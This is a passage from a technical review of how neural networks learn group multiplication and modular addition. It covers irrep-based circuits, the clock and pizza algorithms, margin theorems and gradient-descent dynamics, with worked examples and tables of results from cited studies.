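For group multiplication, the array splits into one part for each irrep. The part for a real irrep of dimension d is equivalent to multiplying two d×d matrices, which takes d³ products by the usual method. Strassen showed in 1969 that seven products, rather than eight, are enough for 2×2 matrices. For modular addition, three products per frequency are enough, or six neurons in a quadratic network. The rank at p = 71 is therefore at most 1 + 3 × 35 = 106, compared with 5,041 products for the lookup table.

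Shutman and colleagues trained their networks by plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss, with no weight penalty. When they restricted all the neurons to one irrep, some runs reached a very low loss as soon as the number of neurons matched the bound. From ordinary random starting weights, the networks needed more neurons than the bound to reach a very low loss. The symmetry group of a 16-sided polygon has four one-dimensional and seven two-dimensional irreps, so 4 + 7 × 7 = 53 products are enough. Networks with 53 neurons answered every pair correctly, but their median loss was 0.002, compared with about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for networks with 72 neurons.

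They also studied "words", longer expressions such as aba, and showed how to bound their rank from the way irreps combine. These bounds can be loose. For aba on S4 the bound is 342, yet a network with 64 neurons answered every pair correctly with a loss near 10⁻⁷. They did not prove that gradient descent must find low-rank solutions, even for modular addition.

A lower-rank circuit can use fewer neurons but have a smaller margin at the same norm. One of Strassen's seven products adds up the diagonal entries of each matrix and multiplies the two sums. By the formulas in the proof of Theorem 9, a neuron for this product scores only 71% as much as the best neuron of the same norm, so a max-margin network cannot contain it. For S3, a quadratic network based on Strassen's method needs 16 neurons instead of 18, but its L2,3 margin is below the maximum.

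### One irrep or all of them?

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, a preprint dated 3 December, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks whose weight is not spread evenly among the irreps. The networks have ReLU activations, biases, 128 hidden neurons and a trainable embedding for each input, and were trained on 40% of the S5 table with AdamW and weight decay. In 20 ordinary runs, they memorised the training set within 400 steps but took a median of 64,050 steps to grok, defined as reaching 95% accuracy on unseen pairs.

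Before training starts, Jeong and colleagues predict where the embeddings will end up. A useful set of irreps must be faithful, meaning that only the identity element maps to the identity matrix in every irrep of the set. For S5, the smallest faithful choice is either of its two four-dimensional irreps, the standard irrep or its product with the sign. Each supplies 4² = 16 lists, which span a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional input space.

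At the end of training, a median of 0.905 of the embeddings' squared size was in the subspace of the standard irrep, compared with about 0.133 at random. The share was above 0.85 in 12 runs and between 0.33 and 0.57 in the other eight. The networks in those eight runs also generalised.

When Jeong and colleagues restricted the embeddings and output weights to this subspace from the start, the median grokking step fell to 150, before the network had fitted its training set. A random subspace of the same size did not work. The restriction builds knowledge of the group into the network, so it isn't a fair way to speed up training, but it shows that the subspace is sufficient.

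They also paused ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings towards the subspace. The networks then grokked 2.4 times sooner, compared with only 1.1 times sooner after an equally large rotation towards a random subspace. This is good evidence that movement towards the subspace affects the delay.

The same experiments are relevant to the coset dispute. A network restricted to the five lists that mark the cosets of a single subgroup had an accuracy below 2%. These lists record where one object goes, which is usually not enough information to work out a product. When Jeong and colleagues extended the lists to cover the full trivial and standard irreps, the network grokked in 150 steps.

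Theorem 9 describes a very different network. For S5, the network must use all six non-trivial irreps, and the construction gives the standard irrep only 32/265, or 12%, of the total cubed norm. The choice of norm could account for much of this difference. The table compares the all-irrep construction with quadratic networks that have 2d³ neurons for each irrep they use. If such a network uses one irrep, its margin is 2g/(d^1.5 (3|G|)^1.5) under L2,3 and 4g/(d³ (6|G|)^1.5) under L2, where g is the smallest gap between d and the character of any non-identity element.

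| Irreps used on S5 | Smallest gap g | L2,3 margin | L2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 2 | 0.000073 | 0.0000065 |
| Standard times sign only | 3 | 0.000110 | 0.0000097 |
| All six non-trivial irreps | – | 0.000133 | 0.0000038 |

The network with all six irreps has the largest L2,3 margin but the smallest L2 margin. Weight decay could therefore favour a single irrep, just as it can favour a few frequencies in modular addition. Other designs might have larger L2 margins, so the best network under L2 may not be in the table.

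The architecture probably contributes as well. The trainable embedding adds a layer of weights, so spreading weight over several irreps increases the L2 norm more than it would without that layer. The network also has far fewer neurons than the 1,190 in the theorem. Neither team changed the norm while keeping the architecture fixed, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of the architecture.

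The margin does not explain which of the two four-dimensional irreps the networks learned. In the table, the standard irrep multiplied by the sign has a margin 50% larger than the standard irrep under both norms. Yet all 20 ordinary runs learned the standard irrep, and Jeong and colleagues say they do not know why. The calculation is for quadratic networks, and ReLU may reverse the order of the margins. The starting weights also matter. When Jeong and colleagues raised the initial share of the sign-multiplied irrep from 0.133 to 0.18, all five networks they trained learned that irrep instead.

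## What are the clock and pizza algorithms, and which does the margin theorem describe?

Theorem 7 and its extensions concern quadratic networks, but the best-known algorithms for modular addition, the clock and the pizza, were described in transformers. Both represent the input numbers as points on circles, but they combine the points differently. The max-margin quadratic network shares one feature with each.

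### The clock

Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo p = 113. After the embedding, an attention layer brings information about a and b to the position where the network outputs its answer, and a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result.

For a frequency k, write α, β and κ for the angles 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p, as before. The clock has three steps:

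- The embedding represents a as the point (cos α, sin α) on a circle, and b as the point (cos β, sin β).
- The attention layer and the hidden layer add the angles by multiplying coordinates: cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and sin(α+β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
- The output weights give each candidate c the logit cos(α+β−κ), which equals cos(α+β) cos κ + sin(α+β) sin κ.

The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the logits.

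Multiplying the coordinates is the difficult step, because linear layers can only add and ReLU can only cut off negative values. An attention head can multiply, because it computes a weight for each input and multiplies that input's values by it. If the weight varies with a and the values vary with b, the output contains products such as cos α cos β.

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding had six strong frequencies, and the later layers used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The output weights read from the hidden layer in ten main directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, a multiple of cos(α+β) or sin(α+β) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the hidden layer's activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(α+β−κ) explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the loss on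 unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

They also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability.

This is strong evidence that the hidden layer computes cos(α+β) and sin(α+β), but it does not show how the ReLU neurons compute them. Later work has also questioned whether attention does most of the multiplying.

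### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues proposed the pizza algorithm as an alternative to the clock. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 with every attention weight fixed at 1. Attention could then add the two embeddings but could not multiply them, and the networks still learned the task.

The pizza starts from the same two points on a circle but takes their midpoint:

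midpoint = cos((α−β)/2) × (cos((α+β)/2), sin((α+β)/2)).

The midpoint's direction gives half the angle α+β. Adding a full turn to α+β leaves the answer unchanged but turns the midpoint's direction by half a turn. The midpoints for a given answer therefore lie along a line through the centre, on both sides of the centre. The area around each line forms a pair of opposite slices, which gives the pizza algorithm its name.

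To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, which removes the ambiguity. Absolute values can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit for c is

|cos((α−β)/2)| cos(α+β−κ).

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

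Take a = 3, b = 4 and p = 5 at frequency 1, where the correct answer is 2. The points are (−0.809, −0.588) and (0.309, −0.951), at angles of 216° and 288°. The clock computes

- cos(α+β) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809
- sin(α+β) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588.

This is the point at 144°, which represents 2.

The pizza algorithm computes the midpoint, (−0.25, −0.769), which lies at 252°, at a distance of 0.809 from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 504°, which is equivalent to 144°. The algorithm approximates this doubling with absolute values. The horizontal coordinate becomes |−0.25| − |−0.769| = −0.52, and the same operation on axes turned by 45° gives a vertical coordinate of 0.35. The resulting point is at 146°, close enough to 144° to identify the answer.

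The table shows the logits from the exact formulas. It includes the pair (0, 2), which has the same answer but points that lie farther apart.

| Candidate c | Clock, either pair | Pizza, (3, 4) | Pizza, (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |

### Why one pizza is not enough

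If two points on a circle are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so one circle is not enough for the pizza algorithm to get both answers right.

When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close. At p = 59, the pizza's logits for the most nearly opposite pairs are 2.7% of the clock's, so a small error elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

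Using several frequencies helps, because points that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One network that Zhong and colleagues studied had circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If a and b differ by 26, their points are almost opposite at frequency 17, where the factor |cos((α−β)/2)| is 0.027. The factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44.

The same network had also learned a partner for each pizza, with numbers placed on a circle at twice the frequency. The midpoint on this circle is already at the angle α+β, so the network does not need to double it. With its sign reversed, the midpoint contributes −cos(α−β) cos(α+β−κ), which favours the correct answer when α and β are nearly opposite. By the end of training, removing all three partners reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the partners form early and that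 weight decay later shrinks them.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared this constant-attention network with a transformer that had normal attention. They used two diagnostics.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a logit responds similarly to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, so it equals 1 when they always point in the same direction. The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are equal. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing a depends on b, so the gradients generally differ. The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the normal one 33.36%.

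Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a−b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same a−b, averaged over all values of a−b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that a−b accounts for most of the variation, as expected if the network uses the pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the normal one 0.85.

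Distance irrelevance is more informative here than gradient symmetricity. Fixed, equal attention makes a network's gradients almost symmetric whatever algorithm it learns, so the symmetricity score of 99.37% is weak evidence for the pizza algorithm in particular. Zhong and colleagues also treat distance irrelevance as the decisive measure and use gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock.

They then kept one circle of the embedding at a time and compared the constant-attention network's logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The formulas differ only by the factor |cos((α−β)/2)|, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in logits that followed the pizza formula exactly. The 75% therefore does not show that the network partly used the clock algorithm.

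The constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a−b. With three circles, it was 91.4% accurate. The normal network was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a−b.

### Attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between these extremes by mixing normal attention with constant attention in different proportions. In networks of width 128, the diagnostics moved from pizza to clock as the share of normal attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share to become clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

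Networks with normal attention do not always learn the clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports one, found after several attempts at width 1,024, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a pizza by the paper's definition. In another network with normal attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. Some networks may also use clocks at some frequencies and pizzas at others.

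Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that answered every validation pair correctly, only 34% of those with one layer had embeddings close enough to circles to count as circular, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for future study.

### ReLU layers as numerical integration

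Zhong and colleagues showed that the hidden layer doubles the midpoint's angle, but trained networks do it with many neurons rather than the few absolute values in the example. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explain how these neurons work together. They studied 151 transformers with constant attention at p = 59, one of them in detail.

Nearly every neuron in that network had one main frequency, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. This is the phase rule of Theorem 7, θu + θv = θw, for a neuron whose two input lists have the same phase. Apart from the factor |cos((α−β)/2)|, a neuron with input phase θ contributes roughly ReLU(cos((α+β)/2 + θ)) cos(κ + 2θ) to the logit for c. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, their sum approximates an integral over θ from −π to π:

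∫ ReLU(cos((α+β)/2 + θ)) cos(κ + 2θ) dθ = ⅔ cos(α+β−κ).

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. The integral gives the right answer because cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave produces a mixture of waves, one of which has twice the original frequency. Only that wave matches cos(κ + 2θ), and the others cancel.

The approximation was accurate to within 3% to 5% at the network's four main frequencies. Yip and colleagues also derived an error bound from the weights alone, which covers every input pair without running the network on each one. The bound is loose, guaranteeing a relative error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency.

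They also found that the logits of these supposed pizza networks resembled the clock algorithm's more than the pizza algorithm's. In the network they examined most closely, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula 86%. When they kept only the part of ReLU that acts as an absolute value, the clock formula explained 85% and the pizza formula 99%.

The difference comes from weaker waves at twice each neuron's main frequency. They contribute a term proportional to −cos(α−β) cos(α+β−κ), the same correction as in the partner pizzas. The factor |cos((α−β)/2)| has an average of 2/π, and its largest wave is 4/(3π) × cos(α−β), or about 0.42 cos(α−β). Subtracting that wave leaves a factor that varies between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. With a slightly weaker correction of 0.37, the clock formula would explain 98.5% of the variance and the pizza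 formula 86%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

The two studies are compatible. Zhong and colleagues compared the formulas after isolating one circle, which removes any correction from a circle at twice the frequency. They also used much stronger weight decay, with a coefficient of 2 instead of 0.01. If weight decay shrinks the partner pizzas, this difference could explain why their complete network still depended heavily on a−b.

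### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and argue that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm. The question matters because the clock and the pizza had seemed to be a counterexample to a wider hypothesis in interpretability research, that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits.

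Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at preactivations, the values that enter the hidden layer's neurons before ReLU. McCracken and colleagues had found that cos(α+θu) + cos(β+θv) describes the first hidden layer's preactivations well, whether the network is a plain MLP, a pizza or a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, if preactivations have this form, the shape formed by all p² input pairs depends on the phases θu and θv. If θu = θv in every neuron, two coordinates describe all the preactivations, and the pairs fill a disc, as midpoints do in a pizza. If the phases vary independently, four coordinates are needed, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A clock would place the pairs on a circle before they reach the neurons, which is impossible under the theorem's assumptions.

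In trained networks at p = 59, including a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, two coordinates explained more than 99% of the variance in the first layer's preactivations at a given frequency. The same was true of MLPs that add the two embeddings. In MLPs that concatenate the embeddings, four coordinates each explained about 25% of the variance.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then recorded which input pair activated each neuron most strongly in 703 networks of each type. By a statistical distance measure, clocks and pizzas were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were 0.17 to 0.21 from the concatenating networks. They also counted the holes in each shape to distinguish discs (no holes) from circles (one loop) and tori (two loops and a hollow interior). In both kinds of transformer, the first layer mostly gave discs, and later layers gave discs or circles.

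### One algorithm or two?

Evidence from other networks is mixed. The transformer in *Assign and Add* has normal attention but doesn't appear to use it to multiply. The vector entering the hidden layer was almost parallel to a sum of one vector for a and one for b. Feeding that sum directly into the hidden layer gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found the opposite. Their network receives images of two letters that stand for numbers modulo 23 and generates an image of the letter for their sum. Its attention weights and the values they multiply were both periodic, mostly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Just before the hidden layer's nonlinearity, separate waves in a and b had largely disappeared, and products such as cos α sin β dominated. The clock algorithm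 requires these products, so attention does perform the multiplication in at least one trained network.

Some evidence also counts against the claim that clocks and pizzas are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed Zhong and colleagues' diagnostics using all 59³ combinations of inputs and outputs, the clock and pizza networks still differed clearly as groups, especially in gradient symmetricity, although many individual networks overlapped and neither diagnostic always separated them. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention also contained a product term, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity.

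A disc that explains 99% of the variance also doesn't show how a network handles pairs of opposite points. These pairs lie near the centre of the disc, where both coordinates are close to zero, so a product term or a wave at twice the frequency could determine the answer there even if it is tiny on average. This may explain how a network with a disc in its first layer can have logits that hardly depend on a−b.

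The clock and pizza formulas clearly differ, since only the pizza fails when the two inputs are opposite points on the circle. Trained transformers, however, seem to fall on a range between the two. Many add sinusoids and then correct the result, and the amount of multiplication that attention contributes varies.

### Where the max-margin network belongs

The max-margin quadratic network adds u(a) and v(b) before applying its nonlinearity, as the pizza algorithm does. But its logits are those of a clock algorithm that uses every frequency k. They are the sum of cos(α+β−κ) over k and do not depend on a−b.

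Squaring makes this combination possible. For one sinusoidal neuron, leaving out the amplitude,

(cos(α+θu) + cos(β+θv))² = (1 + cos(α−β+θu−θv)) × (1 + cos(α+β+θu+θv)).

Under the phase rule, the second bracket and the output weight together produce cos(α+β−κ), as in Gromov's construction. The first bracket makes the neuron's contribution depend on a−b. If u and v had the same phase in every neuron, this bracket would always be 1 + cos(α−β), which is zero for opposite points, so the network would have the pizza algorithm's weakness.

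The eight-neuron groups of Morwani and colleagues avoid this because θu−θv differs by half a turn between the two neurons of each pair, which cancels the terms that make the amplitude of cos(α+β−κ) depend on a−b.

Every max-margin network must achieve a similar cancellation, because Theorem 7 requires the same lead on every pair. We can calculate the cost of giving u and v the same phase. Three neurons per frequency are enough for such a network, with input phases of 0°, 60° and 120°. If it uses all frequencies equally, its lead over an answer that is wrong by d is proportional to

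Σ (1 + cos(2πk(a−b)/p)) (1 − cos(2πkd/p)), summed over k from 1 to (p−1)/2.

When a and b differ, this equals p/2 for most wrong answers, as in the max-margin network. But it is only p/4 for the answers 2a and 2b, which are off by ±(a−b), so the L2,3 margin is exactly half the maximum. Under L2, using three neurons per frequency instead of six increases the network's margin, but it is still 29% below that of the six-neuron design with all frequencies.

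The theorem therefore describes a network with the pizza algorithm's order of operations and the clock algorithm's logits. The most similar trained networks are the MLPs that concatenate their embeddings. These MLPs have separate weights for a and b and form a torus. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that, in networks with one hidden layer, concatenating the embeddings instead of adding them gave a much higher distance irrelevance.

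### Margins in ReLU networks and transformers

Theorem 7 does not extend to ReLU networks or transformers. None of the papers on clocks and pizzas discussed above computes the largest margin for either algorithm in these networks, so it is not known which algorithm, if either, would maximise the margin.

The clock and pizza algorithms can be compared in a limited way for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The comparison assumes that the weights are pure sinusoids, all frequencies have equal strength, and there are many neurons with evenly spread phases. If u and v have the same phase in each neuron, the logits at each frequency include the pizza algorithm's factor, |cos((α−β)/2)|. If the two phases vary independently, this factor averages to 2/π and the logits match the clock algorithm's.

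The wave 4/(3π) × cos(α−β) in the pizza's factor reduces the lead over the answers 2a and 2b by half its height, just as cos(α−β) does in the quadratic network. The smallest lead is therefore proportional to 2/π − 2/(3π) = 4/(3π) for the pizza's logits, when p is large, and to 2/π for the clock's. At the same L2 norm, a network with the pizza's logits has about two-thirds of the margin of one with the clock's. This favours clock-like logits, but only between these two designs, and the best ReLU network may be neither.

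A proof for ReLU would have to find the best single neuron without the short expansion that squaring allows. That neuron may not be a pure sinusoid, since trained ReLU neurons only come close to one. The proof would then have to combine the best neurons into a network and find a distribution over the input pairs that certifies the network's margin as the maximum. If the network's lead varied with a−b, as a pizza network's does, this distribution would have to concentrate on the pairs with the smallest lead instead of being uniform.

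Transformers are also harder to analyse because a softmax normally makes their attention weights add up to 1 however large the network's weights are. Scaling all the network's weights changes where attention goes, so the logits do not grow by a fixed power of the scaling factor, and the normalised margin loses its usual meaning. Fixing the attention weights removes this problem. Without biases and skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged), the constant-attention transformer has six weight matrices in sequence and a degree of homogeneity of 6. But all its neurons share one embedding, so the norm no longer splits into a separate part for each neuron, and the proof of Theorem 7 can no longer go from the whole network to a single neuron.

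## Does gradient descent reach the largest-margin circuit?

Theorem 7 identifies the quadratic network with the largest margin, but training could still end at a different network. The theorem of Wei and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns global minimisers, which gradient descent may not find. Other theorems describe training itself, either near its end, when the loss is close to zero and the weights are large, or at its start, when the weights are small.

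### When the loss approaches zero

Lyu and Li analysed gradient descent without weight decay on homogeneous networks. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, so once the total loss over the training set falls below log 2, the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, if the steps are small enough, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved for a broad class of networks that the direction of the weights (the weights divided by their norm) also converges.

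The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest L2 margin. At such a point, no small change of direction raises all the smallest leads in proportion to the size of the change. Every global maximum satisfies these conditions, but so do many networks with smaller margins. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* showed that some of these networks are not even local maxima.

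The four quadratic designs compared earlier for p = 13, with one, two, three and six frequencies, all satisfy the first-order conditions under L2, yet their L2 margins differ by up to a factor of four. We can check the conditions using the correct answer's average lead over the closest wrong answers, across all inputs. In each design, the gradient of this average with respect to each neuron points in the neuron's own direction and has the same size for every neuron, so following it only scales up the network.

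A network with only frequency 1 is also hard to improve gradually. A new neuron of norm ε at another frequency changes the leads in proportion to ε³ but uses ε² of the squared norm. When ε is small, the norm it uses outweighs any gain in the leads. The convergence theorems are therefore consistent with training that ends with a quarter of the margin of a known alternative.

### How a frequency grows inside a neuron

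He and colleagues studied the start of training in a quadratic network with small initial weights, trained on the full addition table. While all the logits are near zero, the cross-entropy is approximately a constant minus the average amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the mean logit. Lowering the loss therefore means raising an average margin, the quantity that Morwani and colleagues maximised one neuron at a time. At this stage the neurons hardly affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron.

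In this network, both inputs share the same weights. For one frequency in one neuron, let r be the amplitude of the input list, s the amplitude of the output list, and D = 2θu − θw the phase error. The approximate equations are

dr/dt = 2p r s cos D

ds/dt = p r² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4s + r²/s) sin D.

The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.

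Under the third equation, the phase error moves towards zero from any starting value except exactly half a turn. While the error is more than a quarter of a turn, cos D is negative and both amplitudes shrink. Once the error is smaller, they grow, and larger amplitudes speed up both the growth and the alignment. The quantity r² s sin D also stays constant, so when both amplitudes have doubled, sin D has fallen to an eighth of its earlier value. The phases can therefore align while the weights are still small.

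After alignment, r approaches √2 s and the growth equation becomes ds/dt = 2p s², so s grows faster than exponentially. Suppose two aligned frequencies in a neuron start with output amplitudes of 1 and 1.1. When the larger has grown tenfold, it is twice the smaller, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times the smaller. A small initial advantage is therefore enough to give the neuron a single dominant frequency.

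He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest initial phase error comes to dominate. With ordinary random initial weights, the outcome depends on both amplitude and phase, and they call the process a lottery. Neurons start with different random weights, so different frequencies dominate in different neurons. The theory also predicts that, in the limit of infinite width, the phases at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, which cancels most of the unwanted terms in the logits.

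The resulting network falls short of the maximum margin. Because u and v are equal, it also raises the scores of 2a and 2b, which halves the margin, as calculated earlier. Training produces the right kind of neuron, but shared weights prevent the neurons from combining to maximise the margin.

The equations are for squared activations, but there is evidence that they capture the important part of ReLU. He and colleagues replaced the activation in a trained ReLU network for p = 23. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and only the |x| term is needed.

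### Learning frequencies in order

*Alternating Gradient Flows* describes training on squared error, also from very small weights. At first every neuron is dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. Each one turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error. When a neuron's norm grows large enough to affect the output, it becomes active, and the loss drops quickly as the active neurons adjust together. This changes the remaining error, and the neurons that are still dormant turn towards the new error.

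The paper calls this correlation the neuron's utility. For one-hot inputs, its largest value at norm 1 is √(2/27)/p^(3/2), which is (p−1)/p times the largest margin in Theorem 7. The same sinusoidal neurons maximise both utility and the margin, but the maxima differ by this factor because utility compares the correct logit with the average of all p logits, while the margin proof uses the average of the p−1 wrong ones.

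The theory also covers other encodings that represent a number a as a list x shifted cyclically by a places. A neuron's largest utility at frequency k is proportional to |x̂(k)|³, so the network learns the frequencies in decreasing order of |x̂(k)|. In one experiment at modulus 20, x consisted of three waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons learned them in that order, using six neurons for each.

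A one-hot vector has the same magnitude at every frequency, so under this theory, only the random initial weights can determine which frequency the network learns first.

The argument has two gaps. The analysis assumes that all the neurons for a frequency become active together, and the paper's proof that the alternating process matches gradient descent covers only a simpler class of networks.

### The role of the data and weight decay

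Wang and colleagues start from the training data instead of assuming that the weights should be written as waves. They use probability signatures, which are conditional frequencies in that data, such as how often each pair of second input and answer occurs for a given first input. These statistics lead to the Fourier basis when the training set is the full addition table.

For XOR, which compares two binary numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they differ, the method instead predicts that the relevant lists contain only two values, +1 and −1 up to scale. Wang and colleagues trained networks on XOR for numbers from 0 to 63, and many neurons developed this pattern.

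They also tested how well the starting weights predict each neuron's frequency. They trained a network of 50 neurons on the full table for p = 7 and simulated a simplified model from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the model predicted it correctly for 93% of those neurons. There are only three frequencies at p = 7, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. This is good evidence for the theory, but a larger modulus would be a harder test.

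With weight decay, a frequency's amplitude in a neuron grows only if it is above a threshold. Suppose the neuron's three lists have equal amplitude x at some frequency and their phases are aligned. Then x changes at a rate of Cx² − λx, where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The threshold is therefore λ/C, and an amplitude below it shrinks to zero.

Wang and colleagues varied λ in networks of 2,000 neurons at p = 113. They trained on 80% of the table and replaced 10% of the training labels with random answers.

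| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Nearly 100% accuracy |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | High accuracy |
| 0.001 | Did not converge | Did not converge | Did not converge |

Weight decay that is too strong shrinks all the weights to zero. At a moderate strength, most neurons shrink, and the few that grow are close to a single frequency. The gradient driving their growth comes almost entirely from the correctly labelled pairs, which may explain why the network can stop fitting the random labels and keep the rule. The zero-decay result is specific to this setting, since some networks described earlier generalised without weight decay.

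He et al. saw a similar pruning effect when they trained a network on 75% of the table for p = 23. While the network memorised its training pairs, several frequencies in each neuron grew at different rates. Weight decay later removed the weaker ones, and the test loss fell sharply.

### Neurons that settle on one irrep

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, from June 2026, extends the analysis from modular addition to every finite group. It proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to a single non-trivial irrep, plus its complex conjugate if the two differ. For an irrep of dimension d, the Fourier coefficients of each list form a d×d matrix, and all three matrices end with rank one.

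The theorem assumes squared activations and the full table. It also assumes a special form of training in which each neuron's three lists keep a fixed norm and change only in direction, while a separate, very small factor scales the output. Training increases this factor only after the directions have settled. The proof also replaces the loss with its small-logit approximation. The approximation is accurate for any fixed length of time if the scale is small enough, but the convergence result holds only as time goes to infinity.

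The proof treats training as ascent on an energy function, which is the average single-neuron score in another form. It shows that every other resting point is either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights that has probability zero.

The energy does not predict which irreps the network learns most often. A neuron can reach a higher energy in a lower-dimensional irrep, as in the earlier S3 example, but in experiments on S4 more neurons learned the higher-dimensional irreps. The paper attributes this to the starting weights, because a higher-dimensional irrep has more lists and so begins with a larger share of a random neuron's weight. Theorem 9 also allows more neurons at higher-dimensional irreps, so the experiment is evidence against the single-neuron score as an explanation, but not against the margin of the whole network.

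The theories differ in what they assume about training:

| Work | Loss | Starting weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alternating Gradient Flows* | Squared error | Small and random | Full table |
| He and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Small, with one frequency per neuron in the main theorems | Full table |
| Wang and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Small and random | Full table, with an error estimate for random samples |
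| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* | Cross-entropy, approximated for small logits | Random directions and a small output scale | Full table |

### A neuron that never becomes a sinusoid

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that a neuron trained on modular addition does not always end with a single frequency. The counterexample is a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table with cross-entropy and no weight decay, for a prime p of at least 5.

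Suppose p = 5, u and v are both (0.5, −1, −1, −1, −1), and w is (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The sum u(a) + v(b) is 1 for the pair (0, 0) and negative for every other pair, so the neuron is active only on (0, 0). The correct answer for that pair is 0, but the neuron gives 0 the lowest score.

Gradient descent reduces the loss on this pair by correcting w and making the neuron less active at the same time. Let g be the amount by which the other entries of w exceed w(0), and let h be the neuron's activation on (0, 0). Both start at 1 and fall, while g² − 0.625h² stays at 0.375. The activation therefore reaches zero when g is still about 0.61. The neuron is then inactive on every input, so it has no gradient and never changes again.

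Each of the network's final lists has one entry that differs from the rest, which are all equal. Subtracting a constant from such a list leaves a multiple of a one-hot list, so its strength is spread equally over all the non-zero frequencies. Each frequency has 2/(p−1) of the total, which is half at p = 5 and 1.8% at p = 113. Nearby starting weights lead to similar results, so random Gaussian initialisation gives such results with positive probability.

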